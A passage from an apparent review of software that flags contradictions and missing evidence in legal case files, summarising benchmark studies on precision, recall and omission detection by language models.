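Many contradictions don't involve time, and software usually looks for these by comparing claims in pairs. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of claims. A file with 200 claims has 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs.

Suppose that ten of these pairs are real contradictions and that the software finds 80% of them, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other pairs. It produces 8 correct flags and about 199 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

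$$\frac{8}{8 + 0.01 \times 19{,}890} \approx 4\%$$

The reader would have to reject about 25 flags for every useful one. If a filter first selects 500 pairs, including all ten contradictions, the same software still finds 8 of them but raises only about 5 false flags (1% of the remaining 490 pairs), so precision rises to about 62%.

False-flag rates can be higher than 1%. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) used a language model to look for contradictions among claims about US Supreme Court rulings. In 249,500 comparisons that should have contained no contradictions, the model flagged 11,352, or about 4.5%. A few of those flags may have been right, because some of the test claims were deliberately false. At a rate of 4.5%, the 200-claim file would produce about 900 false flags.

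*CaseFacts* also shows how a filter can work. The researchers had 7,583 claims and more than 25 million possible pairs from different cases. They scored the similarity of each pair with an embedding model, which converts each claim into a list of numbers so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. They then took up to 1,000 pairs from each band of scores and asked a language model to find the contradictions. About 95% of those it found had scores between 0.70 and 0.95, which makes sense because two statements usually have to be about the same subject to conflict. Only 199,203 pairs fell in that range, and the model marked 1,946 of them as contradictory.

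The 95% figure probably overstates how well the filter works. The researchers sampled the same number of pairs from most bands, but more than 99% of all pairs lay outside the chosen range. If only one in 10,000 of the pairs outside the range were contradictory, there would be about 2,500 contradictions there, more than the model found inside the range. The claims were also short statements of legal principle in a uniform style, unlike what witnesses write.

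Some conflicting statements share hardly any wording. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that checks a US police department's written policies. One rule said that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, and another required uniform on extra-duty jobs. A similarity search did not place either rule among the other's 20 closest matches. On a small sample, it put only 57% of conflicting rules among each other's ten closest matches. If a filter kept six of the ten contradictions in the 200-claim file, the software would find about five of them, and precision would be about half.

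Part of the solution is to add context before searching. The *CLASH* software puts a sentence before each clause to explain what the clause does and whom it covers. It also asks a language model to invent a clause that contradicts the real one, then favours clauses that resemble the invented one. In one collection, this reduced about 1.5 million possible pairs to 31,000, and a quick check by a language model left 490 for closer examination. The filter lost 8 of the 100 contradictions the researchers planted, and no later step could recover them.

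For witness evidence, matching on people and times may work better than matching on wording. The supervisor's "I left at 13:30" looks nothing like a gate log entry with a card number and a time, but both concern his movements on the same afternoon. Another option is to run a quick comparison of everything and then look closely at whatever seems suspicious, as one version of *Policy Central* does. Cost need not rule this out for a few hundred claims, and false flags are a greater obstacle. Baker and colleagues paid $13 to have a model judge about 4,800 pairs, so at the same rate the 19,900 pairs among 200 claims would cost about $54.

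### Testing a pair and writing the flag

The standard test is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model labels the second of two passages as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. NLI models are fast, but they normally process the two passages without the surrounding context. "She fell on 3 March" and "She fell on 2 March" contradict each other only if both are about the same fall, so the label's reliability depends on whether the software matched the passages correctly beforehand.

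A language model can instead answer the question directly. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods on artificial legal documents. After a similarity search, an NLI model labels each pair of statements. GPT-4o then assesses whether both statements could be true in each pair that the NLI model labelled a contradiction or was unsure about. The system weights each answer by the model's stated confidence, so when the two disagree, it uses the more confident answer, even if that answer is wrong. People then review the results.

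Surrounding text can resolve an apparent conflict, as it would if the supervisor's statement continued, "I came back for my keys at about two." When the *CLASH* system gave GPT-5.1 the five clauses on either side of each passage, false flags in one collection fell from 29 to 5, but the model missed five more real contradictions. Letting the model search for further evidence made it less accurate. According to As Sami and colleagues, the wider search supplied unrelated information that the model used to explain conflicts away. The model was then doing the adjudicator's job of finding reasons for conflicts, instead of just noticing them.

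The finished flag should quote both passages and give the location of each. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) separates finding these passages from deciding whether a document is inconsistent. A program can correctly detect a contradiction and still point to the wrong lines.

Software can also misquote its sources. In *Policy Central*, the model takes one of its two quotations from a rewritten, one-sentence version of the rule, and no code checks either quotation against the original. An adjudicator who relied on a flag containing a misquotation could confront a witness with words they never used. A simple remedy is for the software to search the cited page for the exact quotation and withhold the flag if the quotation is not there. Zhyrko and colleagues ran a similar check on the quotations in their test data.

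*ContraVis* (2026), a tool for reviewing contracts, highlights conflicting passages in the document. The reviewer can mark each conflict as a true contradiction, a false one, or an exception that the context explains. The tool also displays a short assessment and a confidence score, which go further than a flag and could influence the reviewer.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap is harder to check than a contradiction because confirming it requires searching the whole file, not just comparing two passages. If the first-aider's affidavit were in the file as a scan with an unreadable first page, the software might report it as missing.

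Finding documents that the file cites but does not contain takes the least judgment. The software collects every reference to a document and checks whether that document is in the file. Even so, "her statement" could mean the affidavit or an earlier unsworn note, and the affidavit may be filed under another name. References can also be indirect. If the worker wrote that she had texted her sister after the fall, a text message presumably existed, although nobody has cited it as evidence.

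When a rule requires certain items, someone must turn the rule into a checklist and decide when it applies. In a Social Security case, for example, software could list the months with no records in the 12-month medical history. But the claimant may simply have had no appointments in those months. The checklist also needs dates, because the duty to keep a record can expire, as in the asbestos case *Johnstone*.

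*Time as Structure* suggests one way to divide this work between software and a person. The software extracts the time limit and the starting event from the statute, and a person confirms once for each statute how to count the days. The calculation can also show that information is missing. In one case, the tribunal had found that a claim was in time, but the judgment did not give the conciliation dates the program needed to reproduce that result. The program calculated the basic deadline and reported that the dates were missing.

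Items that one would merely expect to find require the most judgment. An entry in the accident book, camera footage or a shift rota could all help in the warehouse case. Whether their absence means anything depends on whether the warehouse had cameras, how long it kept the footage and what the parties dispute. The file may contain none of this information.

The expected items also vary with the type of case. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests built from real environmental enforcement cases. Each test has a scoring guide that specifies the key facts and evidence. Water pollution cases emphasise where the discharge went and which body of water received it, while solid waste cases focus on storage, transfer and disposal. People reviewed all the guides.

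Whoever writes an expected-evidence list largely decides which absences the adjudicator will notice. If a list for workplace injuries contained only medical records and payslips, the software could flag gaps only in the worker's evidence. If the list also included the accident book and camera footage, the software could flag gaps in the employer's evidence too.

### What software can compare in expert reports

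Opposing experts often disagree, and the parties usually know that before the hearing, so software is more useful for showing whether the experts started from different facts. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether the fall caused the warehouse worker's back pain. One assumed that she had never had back trouble before, and the other noted that she had been treated for it the previous year. A flag can quote both passages to show this conflict of fact. Her earlier medical records may settle it, and each doctor can then say whether the answer changes their opinion.

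Even if both doctors accept that she had earlier treatment, they may disagree about the cause of her pain. One may think it was mainly the fall, while the other blames ordinary wear. An NLI model could well label these opinions as a contradiction, but the adjudicator would learn nothing new from the flag. Choosing between the opinions means weighing the doctors' reasoning and expertise.

The software should therefore list the facts that each expert assumed and compare only those, both with each other and with the rest of the file. Comparing them with the file matters legally because one of the exceptions in *TUI* applies when the factual evidence contradicts what an expert assumed. In *Johnstone*, comparing the experts' assumptions with each other could have shown that they understood the garage worker's "one day a week" with asbestos differently, but the judge would still have had to decide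 what the worker meant.

Facts and opinions can be hard to separate. A doctor might write, "She fell heavily, which explains the bruising." The fall is the patient's account and the explanation is the doctor's opinion, but "heavily" could be from either. Metropolitansky and Larson treat this kind of uncertainty as an ambiguity, and Claimify leaves out the sentence if the context does not resolve it. With an expert report, someone can ask the doctor whose description it was.

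## Controlled tests of finding contradictions

Researchers usually measure how well software finds contradictions by inserting statements that conflict with something already in a document. The share of these conflicts that the software flags is its recall. High recall means little without reasonable precision, the share of flags that are correct, because software could find every contradiction by flagging every pair of statements.

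ContraDoc, an early test dataset that Li, Raheja and Kumar published in 2024, has 449 documents with one planted contradiction each and 442 with none. According to Mantravadi and colleagues, ContraDoc showed that GPT-4 struggled with subtle contradictions in long documents and that trained human readers also missed many. Later tests use longer collections and newer models, and one compares two ways of presenting the same facts to a model.

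### Solving a case and checking its facts

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, planted contradictions about marital status, filing status or dependents in 91 short US tax cases with known answers, producing 108 contradictory versions. In one, a married couple files their 2017 taxes both separately and jointly. Six language models had to calculate the tax due, or give no answer if the facts did not settle it.

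On the original cases, four of the models came within 10% of the correct tax at least 89% of the time. On the contradictory versions, they gave the original answer 63–76% of the time. For instance, GPT-5 mini gave Alice's tax as $6,621, which is correct if the couple file separately, without flagging that the facts also had them filing jointly.

The researchers then asked the models only whether the same facts were sufficient and consistent. The four accurate models now flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini flagged that the couple could not have filed both ways.

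The paper does not establish why solving a problem leads models to miss the contradiction in it. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing fact stops the calculation, whereas a contradiction still leaves a usable value at every step, so the model picks one of the conflicting values and continues.

They also combined the two tasks in what they call a contradiction gate. The model solves the case and checks the facts in a separate request. If the check finds a contradiction, the gate withholds the answer. A false alarm therefore discards an answer that may have been right.

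| Model | Accuracy on original cases | Contradictory cases declined when solving | Contradictions flagged when checking | Accuracy lost to the gate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0 |
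| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without working through the steps first, which may explain their poor arithmetic. The gate did not lower their accuracy, partly because the answers it wrongly withheld were incorrect anyway.

Solving the case several times was a poor substitute for checking for contradictions. The researchers ran each of the four accurate models three times and treated disagreement between the answers as a warning, but this caught only 11–35% of the contradictions. Most of the models used a setting that makes repeated answers very similar, so more varied attempts might catch more.

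The accurate models flagged at least 95% of the conflicts about filing status but only 30–59% of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents were not strict contradictions, because a taxpayer's child counts as a dependent only if the child meets tests such as age and support. A model that did not flag a taxpayer with a child and no dependents may have been right about the law. An adjudicator would probably still want to see such a case, so the software's instructions should cover apparent conflicts as well as strict ones.

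### Why checking should be separate from drafting

Drafting a decision or a summary of the facts is closer to solving a case than to checking it. In the warehouse case, drafting software might give 13:30 as the time the supervisor left and leave out the gate log. The draft would contain a finding of fact that no adjudicator had made, and nothing in it would prompt the adjudicator to look for the other time. It is safer to check the documents as a separate task and show the adjudicator the conflicts before anyone asks for a draft.

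The tax test allowed only a number or no answer, so the models couldn't mention a conflict in words, as they could in a draft judgment. But letting a model describe conflicting evidence may not be enough to stop it from picking a side. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and they could answer that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases.

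When the same model does both jobs, the separate check may miss a conflict that the model has already overlooked. Across the six models in the tax test, the check did not report about 23% of the contradictions as contradictions, so a check that reports no contradictions is weak evidence that a file is consistent. Sadowski and Chudziak did not test whether a different model would catch the contradictions that were missed.

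### Conflicts within and between documents

The tax cases are a few sentences long. *LegalWiz* used 50 artificial business and legal documents about a fictional aerospace company, with contradictions planted both within single documents and between pairs of them. Mantravadi and colleagues compared an NLI model, GPT-4o and a combination of the two. People labelled all the pairs that any of these had flagged, together with the planted ones. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

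| Detector | Within a document: found, of 38 | Within a document: false flags | Between documents: found, of 51 | Between documents: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 31 | 52 | 34 | 178 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 45 | 96 |
| Combination | 34 | 4 | 39 | 20 |

Within documents, the NLI model had 81.6% recall and 37.3% precision, so nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Between documents, its recall fell to 66.7% and its precision to 16.0%, or about five false flags for every correct one. The combination had the best precision in both settings, at 89.5% within documents and 66.1% between them. It missed six conflicts between documents that GPT-4o would have found, but it raised 76 fewer false flags.

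These recall figures are probably too high, because an accidental conflict between two documents was never counted if all three detectors missed it. Human reviewers who rated the finished documents for quality noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases.

Conflicts between documents matter most in a case file, where each witness usually has a separate statement. They are not harder to detect in every test. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models detected conflicts between two documents more easily than conflicts within one, and that most models did better when the conflicting statement was important. That is a concern for legal files, where a passing detail, such as a date in a medical report, can turn out to matter a great deal.

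*CLASH* used documents closer to real paperwork: As Sami and colleagues planted contradictions in real staff policies. The system's first stage selected pairs of clauses, and GPT-5.1 then judged them. It found 76 of 100 planted contradictions in a local government's policies, with 5 false flags, and 43 of 50 in a university's regulations, with 6 false flags. The false-flag counts are slightly low because they leave out cases where the system matched a planted clause with an unrelated real one.

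In the local government policies, the models found 82–94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between documents. The gap was smaller in the university's policies. Recall in the local government policies was also 12 to 22 percentage points lower for subtle contradictions than for obvious ones. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted discrepancies in more than 7,500 contracts, and leading models also often missed the subtle ones. The models were even worse at explaining why a discrepancy mattered legally, though flagging one does not require that explanation.

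The first stage had already missed 8 of the local government contradictions, and GPT-5.1 rejected another 16. In most of its rejections across the two collections, the model treated the two clauses as governing different situations. A program could similarly treat the worker's and the doctor's accounts as describing two separate falls.

As Sami and colleagues also tried the simplest approach, giving a model a whole document and asking for its contradictions. Two models, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, found more than 90% of the planted contradictions this way, but they raised seven or eight false flags for every correct one. An adjudicator who uploaded a statement to a chatbot and asked the same question might therefore get a long and mostly wrong list.

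### A test that punishes false reports

In most of these tests, a false flag lowers precision, but the correct flags still count. The contradiction task in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* is stricter. Yang and colleagues took evidence from real Chinese environmental cases, had GPT-5.5 write additional items that conflicted with it, and reviewed these by hand. The model under test must list all the valid items and all the contradictory ones, and explain each conflict. The whole answer fails if it omits or adds a single item, or reports a contradiction in a file that has none.

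The five models with the best overall results scored between 22.5 and 29.1 out of 100 on this task. GPT-5.5 scored 26.4, even though it had written the conflicting items. It scored 97.3 on extracting individual pieces of evidence, so reading the documents was evidently not its main difficulty.

The low scores partly reflect the marking. Suppose a file contains eight items and a model classifies each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all eight right is

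$$0.85^8 \approx 27\%$$

A model could therefore get most individual items right and still score 27. This score is not comparable with a recall of 27%.

The task also requires software to judge which evidence is valid, as well as flag contradictions. In one example, a livestock farm is accused of discharging too much phosphate. Official samples averaged 0.87 milligrams per litre, above the limit of 0.5, while the farm's own monitor never exceeded 0.38 that day. The monitor had no calibration record and stood about two metres from the official sampling point. The instructions require the software to identify the "genuine and valid" evidence that supports the violation and, separately, the contradictory or abnormal evidence, so it would fail if it quoted both readings without choosing between them.

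That would be the right output for an adjudicator. The missing calibration record may well be a good reason to distrust the farm's figures, but the farm should have a chance to answer the point. The valid items are those that support the violation, so a system trained to do well on this task could also learn to favour the enforcement agency.

### Finding the sentences that conflict

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* used ContraDoc to measure how often a model quotes the contradictory sentence. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the documents that contained a contradiction, but it quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of them. It also reported contradictions in 40% of the documents that had none. Asking it to review its own answer reduced these false alarms to 14%, but it then recognised only 67% of the contradictory documents.

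The researchers tried a method called redact-and-retry. The software deletes the sentences the model has quoted and asks again until the model finds nothing more. It then asks the model to shorten the combined list. The full method raised the share of planted sentences the model quoted from 54% to 57%. Without the shortening step, the share was 63%, but the reader got an average of 6.4 sentences per document instead of 2.3.

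Documents with two planted sentences, made by joining ContraDoc documents in pairs, were much harder. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly reported a contradiction in 88% of them but never quoted both planted sentences. Redact-and-retry found both in 35% of the documents, but the final shortening step reduced this to 5%.

In a legal case, a program that stops searching early can produce one-sided output, for example by flagging only the date discrepancy in the warehouse file. Repeating the search and comparing claims pair by pair both help, but a filter that shortens the list for the reader's convenience can undo the benefit.

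GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can be far better at parts of this work. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, while o4-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, recognised it in 99%. The results for *LegalWiz* and redact-and-retry are therefore better evidence of where errors arise than of how often a current model makes them. The newest model with a contradiction-detection score in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, which is itself no longer among the latest.

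### Real conflicts and real testimony

Most of this research uses planted contradictions. Sami and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Schumann and Marx Gómez of 46 studies on conflicts in regulatory documents, which found that 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. Researchers who plant conflicts know the correct answers in advance, but planted conflicts tend to be cleaner than those that arise by accident.

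Precision can be much lower on documents without planted contradictions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested language models on ten real privacy policies. The models reported 120 contradictions, and manual checking confirmed 18 of them, or 15%. Each of the 18 was missed by at least one combination of model and instructions. Two older tools built for privacy policies found no genuine contradictions.

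*CLASH* also found real conflicts, three in the university's regulations and two in US Defense Department personnel rules. For example, one university regulation allows the dismissal of employees without permanent status and gives them no right to file a grievance about it, but another lets them file one if the university wrongly applies a regulation. People confirmed all five conflicts against the original documents. Nobody knows how many others those documents contain, so the system's recall on real conflicts is unknown. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a dataset of real inconsistencies, although encyclopaedia articles are very different from witness evidence.

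People may also disagree about whether two statements conflict at all, and a test that only labels each pair as a contradiction or not leaves out this uncertainty. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses such disagreements to test 13 models on writing an explanation that would make two apparently contradictory statements compatible.

Some tests deliberately exclude the way witnesses express themselves. The *LegalWiz* instructions ban words such as "may", "might" and "sometimes" from the planted statements, and Sadowski and Chudziak also kept hedging out of theirs. A witness is more likely to write, "I think I left at about half past one." The *LegalWiz* detector also skips sentences of fewer than ten words, which would exclude many short answers. The length limit in *CLASH* would do the same.

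*TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testimony by testing models on 306 puzzles from detective video games. A typical puzzle has about six witness statements and 21 pieces of evidence, and the model must name a statement and the piece of evidence that contradicts it. In one puzzle, a witness claims to have spoken to nobody until the final bell, but the victim's diary records a meeting with him. The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-R1, found the right pair 45.72% of the time. Accuracy fell as the number of reasoning steps increased.

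That is far better than guessing, and newer models may do better. But the model is told that every puzzle contains a contradiction, so the test does not show how often it would flag an honest and consistent witness. The researchers also removed puzzles with loose contradictions and reworded others to make the logic stricter, whereas real case files are not edited this way.

None of these tests uses verbatim statements from real witnesses or interviews conducted through an interpreter. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* has a separate task with full transcripts of officials questioning company staff, but software generated the transcripts from scripts. The model has to find the staff's answers that involve deception, concealment or misleading conduct, and the five leading models scored between 53.6 and 61.4. This requires the model to make credibility findings, because it must decide whether someone is deceiving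 the official. The researchers can mark the model's decisions only because the script specifies how the fictional employee behaves.

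## Controlled tests of finding missing evidence

Software can show a contradiction by quoting both passages, but it can't quote missing evidence, so it needs some indication of what the file should contain. Occasionally the task provides one, as in the tax cases, where a missing fact could stop the calculation. Usually it does not, and models that easily detect an added sentence often miss a deleted one.

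### Lines deleted from poems and code

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models two versions of the same text and asked which lines were missing from the second. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, and the researchers had deleted about 10% of the lines. They marked the answers with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

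$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on the number sequences but 30.9 on code. A simple program that compares the two versions line by line could have solved the whole test.

The researchers then gave three of the models a matching test with insertions, adding lines from Harry Potter to the poems and code. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

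Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each part of a text to the other parts. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to, unlike an inserted one. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code from 35.7 to 64.9. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also reveals where the deletions are.

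The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for legal work, where a file of several hundred documents may be missing only one.

Newer scores are much better on simple texts. Researchers reran the test for *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing such experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code it scored 23 or 45, depending on the instructions. With either set it found more than 92% of the deleted lines, but it listed 13 to 26 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. With one set of instructions, the score across all the texts rose from 71 on the first run to 96 after the researchers split the work into chunks, added automatic checks and repeated the parts that failed.

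More recent models can make the opposite mistake and report something that is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on pictures of objects with one part removed. When listing the parts they could see, the models included the removed part for 20–49% of the pictures, depending on the model. Case files contain few pictures like these, but a model might similarly report a signature on an unsigned form because such forms usually have one. Software that marks an item as present should therefore link to the page where it found the item.

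### Facts left out of clinical notes

*AbsenceBench* is easier than legal work in one important respect, because the model can compare the edited copy with the complete original, while nobody has a complete original of a case file.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test using clinical notes. Some doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and a second model may check the draft against the transcript. The researchers tested whether this second model detects omissions from the note. Such notes can later become evidence, and if the software omits a symptom that a patient mentioned, her later account could appear to contradict her medical record.

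The test set contained 500 pairs of notes, each made up of an intact note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained added or altered content. The main results cover 495 of the pairs.

The eight reviewer designs covered every combination of three choices. The reviewer either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it either once or eight times.

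The first measure was how often a reviewer rated the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight reviewer designs scored 0.79–0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50–0.63 when it had been left out, which is at best not much better than guessing.

In practice a reviewer sees one note and has no intact version to compare it with. The design with the best score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking whether a note was complete, yes or no, produced many more flags, but about a third of the intact notes were flagged too. Rewording the instructions, repeating the question and having software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable reviewer either.

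These eight designs ran without step-by-step reasoning, to reflect the usual limits on cost and time. Allowing one of them to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs. A Gemini reviewer also did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and at most 3.6% of the intact ones. Both model families were still much better at finding added or altered content than omissions.

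People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is only indicative, because that study used a different task and different texts, and Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers themselves.

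### Listing the facts and checking each one

Two methods partly restored detection of missing evidence. Both use a list of facts and check each one separately, instead of asking "Is anything missing?"

In the pipeline, a model first lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another stage removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the software flags the note if a fact graded critical is missing. The other method makes a single call to a model that can reason at length, and instructs it to list the facts and check them all before scoring the note.

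| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Intact notes that it flagged | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs on omissions | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its importance |
| Single call with a list | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

If 30 of 100 notes had an omission, then at these rates the pipeline would correctly flag about 7 notes, wrongly flag 2 and miss 23. The single call would correctly flag 11, wrongly flag 4 and miss 19. Both are improvements, but if either one doesn't flag a note, that is only weak evidence that the note is complete.

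The single call costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline and finds more, but a low score is only a reason to look again. An adjudicator needs to know which item is missing, so the pipeline's output is closer to a proper flag.

When the researchers gave an ordinary reviewer the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate present-or-absent answers from a similar list reached 0.79, so the list alone did not produce most of the gain.

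Averaging those answers loses much of the information. One missing fact among 38 barely changes a completeness score. Intact notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any absent critical fact found 20.6% of the omissions in one set of notes, while flagging notes with a low average found 7.6%. A program that reported a case file as "95% complete" would have the same problem, since the missing 5% might be the one document the case depends on.

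The importance grades also determine how many flags the reader sees. When facts graded as merely supporting were included, the pipeline flagged 59.0% of the notes with an omission, but also 35.7% of the intact ones. In a legal case, grading facts this way would mean judging their materiality.

The rates changed again on 261 real notes written by commercial software. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on the other notes may have been correct, catching omissions that the earlier human and machine checks had missed. A court could not rely on a supplier's published error rates unless it also tested the software on the court's own files.

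Checking for omissions also cannot replace checking for contradictions. The pipeline's completeness score was worse at detecting added or altered content than any of the eight simple designs, because a false statement does not remove any of the facts on the list.

### When the missing fact appears somewhere else

Both methods failed when a note lost its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single call flagged 4.

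In 55 of the 61 examples that the researchers built, the surviving mention of the deleted information was under a different heading. For example, a note might no longer record an examination finding but still refer to it in the diagnosis. The finding is arguably not missing from such a note, but a doctor looking in the usual place might not see it.

Case files probably contain even more repetition than clinical notes, because witnesses, experts and lawyers all describe the same events. Suppose the warehouse employer's response summarises what the first-aider saw, but the first-aider's affidavit is missing. Software that looked for the first-aider's account would find the summary and raise no flag, and the adjudicator would have only the employer's version. The software should therefore check for the document as well as the information in it.

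### Tests on legal documents

Researchers do not seem to have published a test in which they removed documents from a real case file and measured whether software detected that they were missing. The closest tests use contracts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted omissions and inconsistencies in contracts, then asked four models whether each contract had a discrepancy. In one of their two collections, the models were right about a third to half of the time for both types of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for more than 92% of the contracts with an omission, but about half of its yes answers were wrong. The models did too badly on both types for their scores to show whether omissions are harder to find in contracts than inconsistencies.

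More specific questions seem to work better. In *ContractEval* (2025), models looked for clauses relevant to a particular legal risk. When a contract contained such a clause, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported that it was missing in 1.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.5% and GPT-4.1 in about 7%. At a rate of 2.5%, checking for 40 items that were all present would produce one false flag on average. These rates cover only clauses that were present, so they do not measure how often a model would notice a missing one.

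*TriBench-Ko* (2026) is closer to a court's work, but its evidence task has models describe the evidence the parties submitted and explain what each item is meant to prove. A model could do this well without identifying any missing evidence.

### The case for an expected-evidence list

Applying the clinical results to case files is an inference from medicine to law. It is reasonable because in both fields an open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for. A question that names the document, such as "Is the first-aider's affidavit here?", is therefore stronger.

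The comparison is imperfect because the clinical software could take its list from the transcript. No document records everything that a case file should contain, so the list has to draw on the rules, the file's own references and knowledge of similar cases. A short list for the warehouse case might look like this:

| Item to look for | Reason for expecting it | Party likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
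| First-aider's affidavit | The employer's response cites it. | Employer |
| Accident book entries for 2–5 March | The parties disagree about whether and when she reported the fall. | Employer |
| Supervisor's shift record for 3 March | His statement and the gate log give different departure times. | Employer |
| Medical records from before the fall | The employer might argue that she was already injured. | Worker |

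Every entry except the affidavit depends on the dispute, so a standard list for workplace injuries would need additions once the claim and response were filed.

A model can correctly report that something is missing from a record and still be wrong to conclude that it doesn't exist. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models know when an absence justifies the answer "no". For example, if a complete index of a conference's papers lists no title containing a certain phrase, there was no such paper, but if the index covers only the main track, the answer is unknown. The models often treated partial records as complete, especially when the text only implied that they were partial. Changing the instructions often reduced this error only by causing the opposite one, in which the models would not draw a conclusion even from a complete record.

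In the warehouse case, if the first-aider's card did not appear in the gate log, that would suggest the first-aider was away only if the log covered every entrance and all staff had to use their cards. The software may have no information on either point. A flag should therefore read "not found in the documents supplied", which leaves open whether the item exists and why it is not there.

### Who should write the list

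The list determines which gaps the adjudicator sees, so having a language model write it may be risky. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at deciding whether a single item belongs on a list than at writing the whole list. In one test, models had to pick out the words that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest model in the main series scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged words one at a time and 0.48 when it wrote the list all at once.

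The models' most common error was leaving items out, and a second review rarely fixed it. When the researchers planted errors in finished lists, models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Missing items are harder to notice because a reviewer has to think of them independently, rather than question an entry already on the page. If reviewers mostly delete doubtful entries, each round of review can make the list less complete.

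The remedy depends on whether there is a clear rule. Chen and colleagues found that models could turn a simple rule into a working program almost perfectly, and that step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.1's difficulty with such lists. When the models had to write tests for computer programs by working out the expected results from a description and examples, reasoning helped one model but not another. By analogy, ordinary code suits a requirement such as 12 months of medical history, but people who have worked on such cases should write the entries that rest on experience. Each party could also propose items the other side ought to have, since it has a reason to think of documents its opponent would rather leave out.

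Software that works from a fixed list can miss problems that are not on the list. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. Software checking a list of injury documents might ignore a letter that mentions a second accident. Asking the software an open question after it finishes the list could catch some of these cases, but the adjudicator should give almost no weight to the answer "nothing else is missing".

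## Experiments on memory, inconsistency and honesty

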